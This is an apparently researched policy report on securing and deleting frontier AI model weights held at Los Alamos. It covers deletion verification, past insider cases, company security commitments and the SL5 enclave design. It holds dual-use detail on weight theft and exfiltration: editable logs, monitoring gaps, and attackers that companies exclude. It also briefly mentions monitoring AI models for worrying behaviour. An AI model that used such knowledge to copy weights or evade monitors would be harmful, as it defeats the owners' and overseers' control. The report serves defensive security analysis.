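An adapter would separate the secrets from OpenAI's property more cleanly. If the laboratory trained one on Restricted Data and left o3 unchanged, the secrets would be confined to the adapter, which is a much smaller file. When the license ended, Triad could destroy the o3 weights and keep the adapter. But the adapter would be useless without o3, so the laboratory would have a reason to keep both.

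### The removal of Claude

The government's 2026 break with Anthropic is the best public example of a large organization removing a company's model from classified systems. According to ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon to Phase Out Anthropic's Claude After Trump Blacklists AI Firm*, President Trump's February order to stop using Anthropic's technology gave the Pentagon and other agencies already using Claude six months to phase it out.

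The Pentagon's instructions followed on 6 March in a memo from its chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, which CBS News described in *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. Commanders had 180 days, until 2 September, to remove Anthropic's products from their systems, including those for nuclear weapons, missile defense and cyber warfare. Only Davies could grant an exemption, and only for critical work with no viable alternative. Contractors had to stop using Claude on Pentagon work within the same period.

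On classified systems, removal largely meant moving work to other models. The military's Maven Smart System, an intelligence and targeting platform from the software company Palantir, contained prompts and workflows built with Anthropic's coding tool. Military Times found that some officials had gone back to Excel for tasks Claude had done, while others delayed the switch or prepared to return to Claude because they expected the dispute to end.

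The Pentagon missed the memo's deadline. On 10 September, Emil Michael said about 90% of the work had moved, Maven had moved "months ago", and the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). On 5 October, 220 days after the order and 33 days after the deadline, the department said it "has ceased the use of Anthropic products". *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, a BBC report republished by MyJoyOnline, also cites several people who said the department had still been using Claude the week before, including in operations against Iran. The move still took well under 12 months, Saunders' lower estimate.

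The public record doesn't show that anyone deleted the weights. Trump's order and the department's October statement concern use, not deletion. The memo called for removal, but nobody has explained publicly whether that meant erasing files, closing accounts or disconnecting software. MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI* quotes the same one-sentence statement, which doesn't mention any check on the result. Anthropic declined to comment to the BBC. The company says it has no access to deployed copies, so it couldn't have checked for itself.

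Deleting the weights was also probably not up to the Pentagon. LLMBase reports that court documents point to Amazon Web Services as the cloud provider. If so, Amazon had the files and could have kept them for another customer or in case the ban was lifted.

The government had little reason to verify deletion. It distrusted Anthropic as a supplier, so it wanted to stop depending on Claude, and an unused copy on a server doesn't interfere with that. Leftover copies should concern Anthropic, which owns them. There were also reasons to keep a copy. Anthropic is still contesting the designation, some users hoped to get Claude back, and government lawyers may have wanted to preserve evidence in a case that partly concerned whether Anthropic could tamper with its models.

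Even non-use was hard to certify. Financial Express' *Anthropic can still be used by Trump’s Pentagon* reports that contractors had to certify compliance, and quotes the contracts lawyer Franklin Turner as saying it was "really hard for most vendors" to certify that they had removed Anthropic from their whole supply chain. Anthropic argued that the designation applied only to customers' direct use of Claude in Pentagon contracts, so a contractor could comply and still have Claude for other work.

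The memo didn't bind the weapons laboratories, which belong to DOE, but the president's order did. If any of them had Claude's weights on its own machines, nobody has said publicly what happened to the files. The Claude episode suggests that if OpenAI and the government had a dispute over o3, officials would announce when the laboratory stopped using the model but say little about the files.

### Proving deletion to an outside company

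OpenAI would want better evidence than a press statement, and the simplest is a certificate. In the NIST draft, a completed certificate records each device's manufacturer, model and serial number, the method and tool used, how staff verified the result, and who signed. The laboratory could give OpenAI a version without the classified details. Chandramouli and Hibbard warn that the value of such records depends on tracking the media from their arrival. If the tracking breaks down, the certificates show only that staff sanitized the listed drives, which may not include every drive that held the weights.

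A witness would provide stronger evidence of deletion. One of OpenAI's cleared researchers could watch staff destroy the key or feed the drives into the disintegrator, and compare the serial numbers with the delivery record. The witness could confirm that everything listed is gone, but would have no way of knowing about an unlisted copy.

Logs could help with that if they record each time someone reads the weights file and where the data goes. Triad's administrators normally control those logs, though, and could edit them. OpenAI could ask for a system that chains each entry to the previous one with a hash and gives OpenAI's cleared staff the latest hash at every visit. The staff could then detect any later edit to older entries.

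A cryptographic test can also check whether a particular machine still has the file. OpenAI fills the storage with random data and asks for it back. Random data can't be compressed, so if the machine returns all of it, there is no room for anything else. With a storage capacity C and an amount of random data R, the most that can be left of the old contents is:

C − R

If the shared file system holds 10,000 terabytes and the laboratory could have compressed the example model to half a terabyte by storing 4 bits per weight, OpenAI would have to fill more than 99.995% of the system to rule out a complete copy. The data would have to be random, because the machine could discard data produced by a short formula and recreate them on request. OpenAI would therefore have to carry about 10,000 terabytes of drives into a weapons laboratory and leave them there. Researchers have designed protocols that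 need less data, but these depend on further assumptions about the machine. Hidden spare capacity on solid-state drives would weaken any version of the test.

Confidential computing is the most promising approach because it would leave no readable copy of the weights outside the chips. If the chips can also prove what software they are running, which is called attestation, OpenAI needs to check only that they no longer have the decryption key to confirm deletion. Current hardware isn't ready for this against a determined opponent. The SL5 draft notes that NVIDIA's Blackwell chips still depend on the main processor for part of this protection, and that vendors don't claim that commercial designs resist physical attacks. Venado's chips are a generation older than Blackwell, and Triad's staff have physical access to them.

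None of these methods can detect a copy made earlier and taken elsewhere. Copying a file leaves the original unchanged, so an inspector who examines Venado on the last day can't tell whether an administrator copied the weights to a drive two years before. Before delivery, OpenAI could make tiny changes to the weights that identify the laboratory's copy, and then recognize the file if it leaked. But the absence of a leak wouldn't rule out theft, since a state that stole the weights would keep them private.

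Proving that the weights were deleted therefore requires records, kept from the day they arrive, of every drive that held them, every time they were read, and every person who could have copied them. If OpenAI didn't negotiate for those records before the weights reached Los Alamos, it can't recreate them when the license ends.

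## What does the record of the weapons laboratories show about insiders and intruders?

People with authorized access caused the best-known security failures at Los Alamos. A scientist copied weapons codes onto tapes that investigators never recovered. Two hard drives disappeared for weeks and turned up behind a photocopier. The laboratory stopped work after two disks were reported missing, but the disks had never existed. Police found classified files in an archivist's trailer home. Outside hackers have also broken into unclassified NNSA systems, though there is no public report that any of them reached a classified network there.

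These cases are the best public evidence about security at the laboratory that now holds o3's weights, although none of them involved a company's AI model and the laboratory has changed operators twice since the first.

### The defenses around a classified machine

Everyone who works with nuclear weapons data needs a clearance. The Department of Energy's *Personnel Security* (2022), an order last amended in October 2024, restricts clearances to adult US citizens, with rare, limited exceptions. Clearance holders must also sign a nondisclosure agreement and have a need to know before they can see any of the data.

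After that, automated checks search government and commercial databases for damaging information about clearance holders. Staff must also fill in the full background questionnaire every five years, until the department finishes its move to the government's newer system of continuous vetting. When someone leaves, their office has three working days to notify the security office, which then has three more to withdraw the clearance.

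Some jobs fall under the stricter Human Reliability Program. Its rules, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Human Reliability Program* (2004), require a Q clearance and yearly reviews by a supervisor, a doctor, management and the department's security staff. Participants take random drug and alcohol tests at least once a year, and some also have a counterintelligence evaluation that may include a polygraph. Officials must resolve any doubt about a person against that person.

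The regime covers people who handle nuclear explosives or the most dangerous quantities of plutonium and enriched uranium, and people who know the weak points in how these are transported. It doesn't mention computer administrators. A catch-all clause covers other positions that could "significantly impact national security", but a manager must first check whether some other control would make the designation unnecessary, then nominate the position, and senior officials must approve it.

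In May 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) issued a rule that would make the reliability program's regulations expire after five years unless it renews them. Most other regulations in the rule got one year. The department gave the program longer because it helps protect staff, facilities and information. The change was due to take effect on 13 July unless the department received significant objections.

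Two-person rules keep a trusted person from being alone with something valuable. *Nuclear Security* (2023), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes the rule for nuclear explosives. The authorized people must stay where they have an unobstructed view of each other or of the items.

The Los Alamos cases shaped controls on removable media, such as portable drives, more than any other defense. In 2014, DOE set up its insider threat program to combine information from its security, personnel and counterintelligence offices about people who may be becoming a threat.

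### Which of these cover an administrator who can read the weights?

Nobody has published the access rules for Venado, so the right-hand column below applies the general rules to a Triad administrator's job.

| Defense | Would it cover an administrator who can read o3's weights? |
|---|---|
| Q clearance | Almost certainly, because Venado handles nuclear weapons information |
| Continuous vetting | Yes, it comes with the clearance |
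| Need to know | Yes, but the job itself supplies the need |
| Human Reliability Program | Only if a manager nominated the position and officials approved it |
| Two-person rule | Unknown; the public descriptions concern nuclear explosives and materials |
| Removable media controls | Yes, though administrators are the people most likely to be able to change them |
| Insider threat program | Yes, if its monitoring extends to Venado's network |

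The defenses that certainly apply are mostly judgments about character, such as whether a person is in debt, has hidden foreign contacts or has lied on a form. These are sensible checks on somebody who might sell a model. But an administrator who passes them gets a great deal of power, and there is no public confirmation of controls that would limit what that administrator can physically do.

The intelligence agencies learned the danger of insiders from Edward Snowden, who had a clearance and had worked as a system administrator for NSA contractors. In 2013 he gave journalists a large number of the agency's secret files. Afterwards the NSA's director announced a two-person rule for administrators.

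### Wen Ho Lee's tapes

Wen Ho Lee was a scientist in the Los Alamos division that designs nuclear weapons. In 1993 and 1994 he moved files from the classified part of the laboratory's computer network to the unclassified part, then copied them onto portable tapes. He added more in 1997. The files included source code for simulating nuclear explosions, along with data the code needed. Prosecutors put the total at 806 megabytes and said the main batch took him about 40 hours over some 70 days.

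At that time one network held both kinds of file, separated by software. Lee's account was authorized on both sides, so he could relabel the files and move them across without breaking into anything.

The laboratory did not catch Lee for years. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) had been investigating him because US intelligence believed China had obtained details of the W88, an American warhead. In March 1999 the laboratory fired him, and investigators who then searched his office and computer found the copying. A Justice Department review led by the prosecutor Randy Bellows later criticized the whole investigation. Lee had signed a form that allowed the laboratory to search his computer, but the FBI didn't learn of it in time, so agents spent years believing they needed a warrant.

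A grand jury indicted Lee on 59 counts in December 1999. He spent about nine months in jail, mostly in solitary confinement, before he pleaded guilty to one count of unlawfully retaining defense information and the government dropped the rest. The judge apologized to him for how the government had held him. Prosecutors never charged Lee with passing anything to China, and nobody has established who leaked the W88 information. Lee said he had made the tapes as a backup and thrown them away. FBI agents dug through the county landfill and didn't find them.

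The experts disagreed sharply about how much harm the tapes could do. Government witnesses told the court that in the wrong hands the files could upset the world's strategic balance. A veteran weapons designer testified for the defense that nearly all of the physics was already public. The files' classification was also unclear. When Lee copied them, many carried a label meaning "protect as restricted data", which the laboratory used for computer material that nobody had reviewed line by line. The government gave them a firmer classification only after it discovered the tapes. Weights fine-tuned on weapons data would be similarly awkward to classify.

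Energy Secretary Bill Richardson halted classified computing at all three weapons laboratories in April 1999 and ordered them to make it much harder to move files from classified to unclassified machines. The department also began polygraph tests. Congress created NNSA later that year, largely because of the uproar over Chinese espionage.

### The hard drives, the phantom disks and the trailer home

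In May 2000, as a wildfire approached Los Alamos, staff went to a vault in the weapons division to secure two hard drives and found them missing. The drives belonged to an emergency team that responds to nuclear terrorism, and they contained technical details to help the team disarm American and foreign nuclear weapons. About two dozen people could enter the vault without an escort, and the rules didn't require anyone to sign the drives out because the government had relaxed its tracking of Secret-level material in the early 1990s.

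The laboratory waited more than three weeks before it told DOE. On 16 June the drives reappeared behind a photocopier in an area that searchers had already checked. The FBI found no evidence of espionage, and prosecutors charged nobody. Most likely, somebody misplaced the drives, panicked, and put them where a colleague would find them. But whoever had them during those weeks could have copied them. In response, DOE tightened its control over vaults and its tracking of large classified databases.

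That tracking system caused the next crisis in July 2004, when an inventory showed that two classified disks were missing. A student had injured her eye in a laser accident the same month, and the director, Pete Nanos, suspended nearly all work at the laboratory. Some of it didn't restart until the following year. DOE told its other sites to stop using classified removable media until they had counted it.

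Investigators eventually concluded that the two disks had never existed. Staff had entered barcodes in the inventory without attaching them to disks. The laboratory dismissed several employees, and DOE cut the University of California's fee for operating the laboratory by $5.1 million. Estimates of the shutdown's cost ranged from about $120 million to about $370 million. The laboratory afterwards reduced its stock of removable media and kept more of it in supervised libraries.

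In October 2006, police answering a disturbance call at a trailer home found signs of drug dealing and hundreds of pages of classified documents, on paper and on a USB flash drive. Jessica Quintana, an archivist with a Q clearance, had taken the documents home while working for a subcontractor that had her scanning old weapons records. She said she had wanted to catch up on work. She pleaded guilty to a misdemeanor and got probation, and investigators found no sign that she had given the files to anyone.

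DOE's inspector general examined the computers she had used and reported within weeks. Staff had left ports open that let users move classified files to portable devices, although the laboratory knew of the danger. Racks holding classified computers weren't always locked. The inspector general also found that the laboratory hadn't separated key security duties, so system administrators could in effect supervise themselves and override controls.

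That last finding, now twenty years old, is the most relevant one for o3. The laboratory moved to close its USB ports and widened drug testing. Energy Secretary Samuel Bodman asked the head of NNSA to resign in January 2007, and the government later proposed fines of $3 million for the University of California and $300,000 for the new operator. A public account of how Los Alamos now divides duties among its administrators would help an AI company more than any of those penalties.

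### Cases since 2015

In January 2015 a federal judge sentenced Pedro Leonardo Mascheroni, a physicist who had left Los Alamos in 1988, to five years in prison. He had offered to help Venezuela build a nuclear weapon and had given what he knew to an undercover FBI agent. Venezuela's government wasn't involved. Mascheroni had resented the laboratory for decades because it rejected his ideas about laser fusion. Searches at the gate could not have stopped him because most of what he offered was in his head.

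Charles Eccleston had worked for DOE and for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. In 2015 he sent about 80 DOE employees an email containing a link that he believed would infect their computers. He thought he was working for foreign spies, but they were FBI agents and the link was harmless. He got 18 months in prison. He would have been useful to a real intelligence service because he knew whom to write to and what they would open.

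The best-documented case of foreign recruitment at Los Alamos is that of Turab Lookman, a materials physicist. He joined China's Thousand Talents program, which pays scientists abroad to bring their expertise to China, and then denied it to a counterintelligence officer. In January 2020 he pleaded guilty to making a false statement, and he received five years' probation and a $75,000 fine. Prosecutors didn't accuse him of passing on classified information. In 2019 DOE had barred its employees and contractors from the talent programs of China and several other countries.

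Strider Technologies, a private intelligence company that sells services to organizations worried about China recruiting their scientists, searched Chinese-language records and reported in 2022 that at least 162 scientists who had worked at Los Alamos returned to China between 1987 and 2021 to support research there. Fifteen had been permanent staff, and at least one had held a Q clearance. Most of the rest were visitors and postdoctoral researchers, many of them doing unclassified science, and moving home to take a job isn't a crime. The count is evidence that China values what people learn at Los Alamos, but it is much weaker evidence that these scientists stole anything.

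The case closest to the theft of weights happened at Idaho National Laboratory, which isn't a weapons laboratory. DOE's inspector general told Congress that the laboratory had dismissed a contractor employee who tried to board a flight to South Korea with proprietary software for designing nuclear reactors. The employee's messages showed an awareness of the export rules and contact with a foreign government. The case is comparable because the software was a valuable, unclassified file that fits on a laptop, and the employee had ordinary access to it.

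### What the auditors found in the insider threat program

GAO examined DOE's insider threat program in 2023, more than eight years after the department created it. The pool of potential insiders is large, at over 13,000 federal employees and 120,000 contractor employees. The government sets 26 minimum standards for such programs, and DOE hadn't fully met seven of them:

- yearly insider threat training for everyone with a clearance
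- checks that people had actually completed it
- reviews of whether the program followed law and policy
- monitoring of user activity on all classified networks
- procedures for getting at sensitive records, such as those of law enforcement
- training for the program's own staff in privacy and civil liberties law
- an annual report to the Secretary of Energy

The monitoring gap matters most for o3. Officials admitted that coverage of the classified networks was incomplete and that they didn't know how many stand-alone classified networks the department had. Venado is too big and well known for headquarters to have lost track of it, but nobody has said whether the monitors cover it fully.

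GAO traced much of the trouble to a divided chain of command. The official in charge worked in the security office, while the center that analyzed warnings about individuals belonged to the counterintelligence office, which sometimes withheld information. The DOE Office of Inspector General (2023) found that the center didn't consistently receive information from the local working groups at the sites. The same analyst might therefore never have seen both a warning from a supervisor at Los Alamos and one from a database at headquarters. One group leader at a national laboratory told GAO that headquarters regarded the insider risk as belonging to the contractor, which for o3 would be Triad.

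Reviewers had told DOE most of this before. They had produced about 50 findings and recommendations since 2015, and the department kept no complete list of what it had done about them. It had finished 10 of the 55 tasks in its 2017–2020 plan when it stopped tracking them. NASA, which DOE had paid for advice, stopped advising it in 2021 because 16 of the 18 risks and challenges NASA had identified six years earlier were still unresolved. NASA's interviewers reported that program officials had called written procedures unnecessary and had said that more documentation might lead to more accountability.

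By spring 2026, GAO had closed five of its seven recommendations as implemented. In December 2024 DOE issued a new order that puts the analysis center under the official in charge and gives the local groups 14 specific responsibilities in place of four vague ones. The two recommendations that remain partly open are that DOE track what it does about reviewers' findings and that it work out what staff, money and technology the program needs.

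GAO based four of its five closures on the text of the new order. In it, DOE set out the clearer responsibilities GAO had asked for, but that doesn't show that analysts now notice more. None of the seven recommendations dealt specifically with monitoring every classified network, so the list doesn't show whether that gap has closed. GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026), a July letter to the Energy Secretary, highlights three areas that need his attention, and insider threats aren't among them. It also counts 270 open recommendations to the department.

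### What they found in NNSA's cybersecurity

A second set of audits covered computers. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons Cybersecurity* (2022) checked NNSA and its contractors against six basic practices for managing cyber risk, such as assigning responsibilities and monitoring continuously for new problems. It divided the systems into three groups: ordinary IT, which includes the computers used to design weapons; the controls of factory equipment and buildings; and the electronics inside weapons or in contact with them.

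Venado presumably belongs in the first group, which had the best results. In that group, NNSA had fully adopted four of the six practices and its contractors had fully adopted three. Both lacked a complete strategy for continuous monitoring. NNSA had not fully adopted any of the six for its factory systems, and GAO's *Nuclear Weapons Cybersecurity* (2023) reported that the agency was still trying to inventory that equipment. The weaknesses in the factory systems are serious for the nuclear stockpile but have little to do with the custody of a model.

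NNSA requires each site's operator to oversee its subcontractors' cybersecurity, but three of the seven operators didn't think their contracts obliged them to. Quintana worked for a subcontractor, and some of the technicians who maintain a supercomputer and replace its failed drives very likely work for one too.

GAO made nine recommendations, and its most recent published notes on them, from 2024, list three as closed. Most of the others depended on a revised NNSA directive on cybersecurity, which NNSA promised first for April 2023, then for October 2023, then for the end of 2024. The continuous monitoring strategy was among the items that depended on the directive. The delay doesn't prove that the networks are insecure, since sites can improve without a directive.

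MeriTalk reports that in December 2025 DOE's inspector general listed the lack of a department-wide framework for governing AI and cybersecurity among the department's management challenges for fiscal 2026. By then, o3 had been at Los Alamos for seven months.

### Intruders and irregular access

In July 2025, hackers exploited a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint, a document-sharing program. The flaw affected only copies that customers ran on their own servers. Microsoft attributed some of the attacks to groups based in China. DOE confirmed that the attackers began reaching its systems, including NNSA's, on 18 July. It said that very few systems were affected because most of the department used Microsoft's cloud version. Journalists found no sign that the attackers had obtained classified information.

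In October 2025 the trade publication CSO reported that one of the victims was the Kansas City National Security Campus, which makes most of the non-nuclear parts of US nuclear weapons. Its sources disagreed about whether the intruders were Chinese or Russian. The campus's production systems are probably isolated from its office network, but outsiders can't confirm that the intruders stayed on the office network.

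An earlier intrusion followed a similar pattern. In December 2020 DOE found that the attackers who had tampered with updates to SolarWinds, a widely used network management product, had entered DOE's networks and NNSA's. The department said the malicious code was confined to business systems. In both intrusions the attackers got in through commercial software that a trusted supplier had sold to thousands of customers, and they appear not to have reached the classified networks.

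The public record may be incomplete, since the government would have good reasons to keep quiet about a breach of a classified network. But isolation should protect Venado from attacks like the SharePoint hack, which required a server that the hackers could reach over the internet. A compromised software update is a more realistic danger, because staff would carry it in themselves.

In April 2025, NPR reported that two members of the Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting team that Elon Musk led, had accounts on two classified networks. One was NNSA's Enterprise Secure Network, which carries nuclear weapons data between sites. DOE first denied that the two members had access, then said that the accounts existed but that nobody had activated or used them.

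If that is right, no harm came of it. An account also doesn't give access to every file. But most defenses described above assume that the officials who grant access follow the usual process, and senior political appointees can put pressure on that process. A company that gives its weights to the government is trusting future officials as well as current ones, and it has no say in who they will be.

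### The insider this record describes

Theft and mishandling look alike at first because either can leave a drive missing or a file in the wrong place, and finding out which one happened can take years. The public record contains much more mishandling than theft. DOE counted about 250 unclassified reports of insider-related security incidents in 2017, around 100 of them serious. According to GAO, most of the incidents were unintentional, such as people sending classified information over unclassified systems or leaving secure areas unattended.

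| Case | What was at issue | How it came to light | Theft or mishandling? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen Ho Lee, 1993–97 | Weapons codes, 806 megabytes | FBI inquiry into a different suspected leak | Deliberate copying; no proof that anyone else received it |
| Hard drives, 2000 | Weapons data for an emergency team | A wildfire prompted staff to check | Probably mishandling |
| Missing disks, 2004 | Nothing | Inventory | Clerical error |
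| Jessica Quintana, 2006 | Hundreds of pages of weapons records | Police call to a private home | Mishandling |
| Mascheroni, sentenced 2015 | A designer's knowledge | FBI sting | Attempted sale of secrets |
| Turab Lookman, 2020 | A hidden foreign affiliation | Counterintelligence inquiry | Neither; he lied about it |
| Idaho contractor, reported 2024 | Reactor design software | Not public | Attempted removal |

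The third column is cause for some alarm. In the two cases where somebody demonstrably carried or copied classified weapons files out of Los Alamos's protected systems, the laboratory's routine controls gave no effective warning. Lee's copying went unnoticed for about five years, and Quintana's was discovered by luck. The only inventory that worked as intended produced a false report of a loss. Routine monitoring has become far more extensive since these cases, and DOE's program dates only from 2014, so the record may understate how well the laboratory would do today.

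Weights differ from weapons data in ways that cut in both directions. Nobody can memorize a trillion numbers, so the problem that Mascheroni posed, and much of the worry about scientists who move to China, hardly applies to them. A thief needs the file, and the one-terabyte example is about 1,240 times as large as everything prosecutors said Lee had copied:

10¹² bytes ÷ (8.06 × 10⁸ bytes) ≈ 1,240

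The size of the example file would have been prohibitive in 1994, and it may still help a monitoring system that looks for large transfers. But it does little to stop someone with a working port, because a modern drive can record the file in about half an hour, a small fraction of the 40 hours that Lee spent. People can also remove large amounts of data unnoticed. Harold Martin, an NSA contractor, took home papers and files over roughly twenty years. Prosecutors estimated that he had up to 50 terabytes when the FBI searched his house in 2016.

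Warhead designs appeal to only a handful of governments, but a frontier model might also appeal to rival companies or criminals, and a buyer could start using it at once. Money is therefore a more plausible motive for taking a model than for taking weapons data, where most publicly known offenders acted out of grievance, convenience or worry about their careers. Clearance investigators do look for unexplained wealth and financial trouble. But someone who would never betray nuclear secrets might find it easier to excuse copying a company's product, especially an older one that no longer earns the company much money.

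Staff at Los Alamos have learned throughout their careers that weapons data is dangerous, and the law on Restricted Data allows life imprisonment in the worst cases. They have not learned in the same way to think of o3 as more than a tool they type questions into. This may matter little while the model's weights sit on Venado's disks, because the laboratory's rules for classified systems protect them anyway, but it would affect whether an administrator reports an unexplained extra copy.

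### Why the known cases don't give a rate

The 250 incidents reported in 2017 come to about one for every 530 of the roughly 133,000 employees. Nearly all were mistakes. The rate depends on how readily people report themselves, so a careless site where staff keep quiet would have a lower rate than a careful one where they report honestly.

The difficulty is worse for theft, because the count leaves out thieves who were never detected. Los Alamos has an unusually long record of late discoveries. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist, passed the design of the plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union in 1945, and investigators identified him only in 1949, from decrypted Soviet cables. Theodore Hall, who did the same, never faced charges, and his role became widely known in the 1990s. Historians named another Soviet source, Oscar Seborer, in 2019, more than seventy years after he worked there. The government learned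 of the W88 leak from a Chinese document and never found the person responsible.

Suppose that N thefts have taken place and that each one has a probability d of becoming public. If the thefts are independent, the chance that the public has heard of none of them is:

(1 − d)ᴺ

If half of all thefts are discovered, the chance that seven thefts would all go undiscovered is less than 1%, so a clean record would be reassuring. If only one in ten is discovered, that chance is about 48%, and a clean record would offer very little reassurance. The argument depends on the discovery rate, d, and we can't estimate it from the known cases because they include only thefts that were discovered.

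The rate of insider incidents can't be calculated well for weights either. Los Alamos has held o3's weights only since May 2025 and hasn't disclosed how many people can read them. The thirty years of insider cases involve weapons data rather than weights, and the rules changed after almost every scandal.

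## How well do AI companies protect weights in their own data centers?

AI companies generally promise to protect their weights from criminals and ordinary hackers. No leading US developer has publicly and firmly promised to stop a foreign intelligence service that makes the theft a priority, or an employee who works on the machines that hold the weights. The known security failures at AI companies mostly involve documents, chat messages and test environments. The two best-known leaks of weights came from outsiders who had received a copy.

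### Which attackers the companies leave out

Anthropic is the most explicit developer about the limits of its protection. Its main security standard is AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which it first applied to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, according to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). To meet the standard's security requirements, Anthropic had to judge a model to be "highly protected against non-state attackers". The company described more than 100 controls, including a limit on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights.

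Eight days before it released Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the standard. The standard had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new text excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones, a change that Anthropic (2026) calls minor in its list of revisions. But Anthropic used "sophisticated" for anyone who has standing access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, criticized the change at the time because it excluded the employees best placed to steal a model. Those employees would include an administrator with the same job as Triad's on Venado.

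The exclusion still appears to stand. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic itself plans to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. It calls for security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" only in its industry recommendations. That level is meant to stop standard operations by leading state-backed groups, and Anthropic recommends it once models can replace scarce weapons specialists or automate AI research. For automated research, it also recommends controls on malicious insiders that would apply even to the chief executive. Anthropic writes that it can't commit to the industry recommendations unconditionally and alone.

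Anthropic's reason is that if careful developers stop to add protections and others don't, the least careful ones set the pace. This is a better argument against pausing development than against guarding weights, because a company whose weights are stolen loses its lead to the thief. When it announced the rewritten policy in February, Anthropic (2026) also gave a technical excuse, citing RAND's 2024 judgment that SL5 was "currently not possible".

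Anthropic has launched "moonshot" research projects on security against the best-resourced attackers. It also plans to log all critical AI development and have AI search the logs for worrying behavior by employees or by the models themselves. It doesn't promise that either effort will stop a spy.

OpenAI describes its controls but not the attackers it expects them to stop. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, lists encryption, detailed logs, approval by more than one person, screening of staff and contractors, monitoring for unusual activity, and rate limits on access to a model's parameters through an interface. The security section doesn't mention a RAND level or exclude any type of attacker, so a reader can't tell whether OpenAI thinks it could stop a state. AI Lab Watch had asked for this information in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of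 the April 2025 revision of OpenAI's other main safety document.

Vague commitments may protect a company legally. California's law on frontier AI allows fines of up to $1 million when a company violates its own framework, and OpenAI published this document partly to comply with that law. It is much harder to show that a company broke a promise of "appropriate security mitigations" than a promise to stop a particular kind of attacker.

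The policies at Google DeepMind and xAI below are from 2025, and either company may have revised them since.

| Company and document | Attackers the company aims to stop | Attackers it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, ASL-3 protections, still its own plan in July 2026 | Non-state attackers and less privileged insiders | Insiders with access to weight systems; states that target the company |
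| OpenAI, governance framework, May 2026 | Not specified | Not specified |
| Google DeepMind, safety framework, September 2025 | Recommends SL2 for several dangerous capabilities and up to SL4 for automated AI research | Depends on which capability a model has reached |
| xAI, risk framework, August 2025 | A "motivated non-state actor" | States, by implication |

The attackers on the list are also getting stronger. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), which explains the company's latest risk assessment to cybersecurity staff, found that models' hacking ability drove more of the assessment's changes, including those to the appendix on weight security, than anything else. A model that finds and exploits software flaws could let a criminal group carry out attacks that once required a state. Protecting weights against "non-state attackers" would then require stronger security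 than it did in 2025.

### What outside ratings measure

SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates how AI companies manage risk, scored the safety frameworks of 12 companies in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. It based its 65 weighted criteria on established practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each company received a percentage on each criterion, with a quotation and a reason for the score.

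Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched its rivals' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so strict standards don't fully explain the low scores. The median for "risk treatment", which includes information security, was 21%.

SaferAI rated companies' written commitments rather than the security of their data centers, so a company would score well if it promised a great deal and did none of it, and badly if its security was excellent but its policy was vague. SaferAI acknowledges this, and also that its scoring involves subjective judgment. Its 34% score for Anthropic also predates the company's 2026 rewrite of its policy.

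Outsiders can learn more from security audits. OpenAI has SOC 2 Type II audits, in which an outside accountant tests whether a company's controls worked over a period of months, and ISO 27001 certification, which covers how it manages information security. It also hires people to attack its systems. But the audits check controls within a scope the company defines, and passing one doesn't show that the controls would stop a foreign intelligence service. No leading developer has published an outside assessment of which RAND level it meets.

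The available expert opinion is discouraging. Gekker and colleagues write that AI companies face state threats "that exceed what any single company can address alone". The experts they consulted ranked a national strategy to deter theft by states as the top priority, followed by better sharing of threat intelligence and incident reports. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI developers, and they disclose that the company could profit from some of the recommendations. It had less to gain from the top-ranked one, which is a job for governments.

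Bengio and colleagues found that most of the industry's risk management was still voluntary at the start of 2026. Their report describes no publicly confirmed theft of weights, but this is weak evidence of how well the defenses work against the strongest attackers.

### The SL5 design

The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit founded in March 2025, has published the most detailed public plan for protecting a company's weights from top-priority state operations. Its draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is dated March 2026 and became widely available in May. The task force assumes an operation with the equivalent of 1,000 people working for years, with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, up to $1 billion, and decades of accumulated access.

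The design's outer layer is an air-gapped network where the company develops, trains and uses its most sensitive models. The network can cover several buildings, including offices in a city, if each building meets all the rules and encrypted links connect them. Researchers can write and run experimental code on the network in confined environments.

Weight enclaves sit inside that network and contain the weights and the machines that must read them for training, inference, fine-tuning or research into a model's inner workings. Only tested and cryptographically signed software may run in an enclave, and nobody may write code interactively inside one. Each enclave must fit within a single facility and can't have a direct network connection to another enclave. The rest of the company sends requests to the enclaves and receives answers.

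Hardware limits the speed of the line that carries those answers. If the weights occupy W bits and the company wants a covert copy to take at least T seconds, the fastest line it can allow is:

B = W ÷ T

For the one-terabyte example and a delay of two years, this gives:

8 × 10¹² bits ÷ 6.3 × 10⁷ seconds ≈ 127,000 bits per second

That is about 16,000 characters of plain text a second, enough for around 600 people reading continuously. Unlike most security measures, the limit works even if nobody notices the theft. But it depends on the weights being much larger than the legitimate output, and the task force says a company needs other controls if they aren't. A company can save bandwidth by removing a model's intermediate reasoning inside the enclave and sending out only the final answer.

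Anything too large for the line has to travel on encrypted physical media. That is manageable for moving a finished model once, but machines training a single model across several sites normally exchange updates constantly. The task force speculates that sites could synchronize by courier once a day, but it lists this among its open questions and accepts that multi-site training may be infeasible under the rule.

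The task force assigns every position one of five sensitivity levels. Staff at the third level must report foreign contacts, and those at the fourth must give notice of travel. The top level is for custodians of the weights, who also accept restrictions on later jobs. Only custodians may enter the most secure areas unescorted, and two authorized people must be present there at all times. A custodian must take part in any operation on the weights that requires two people's approval.

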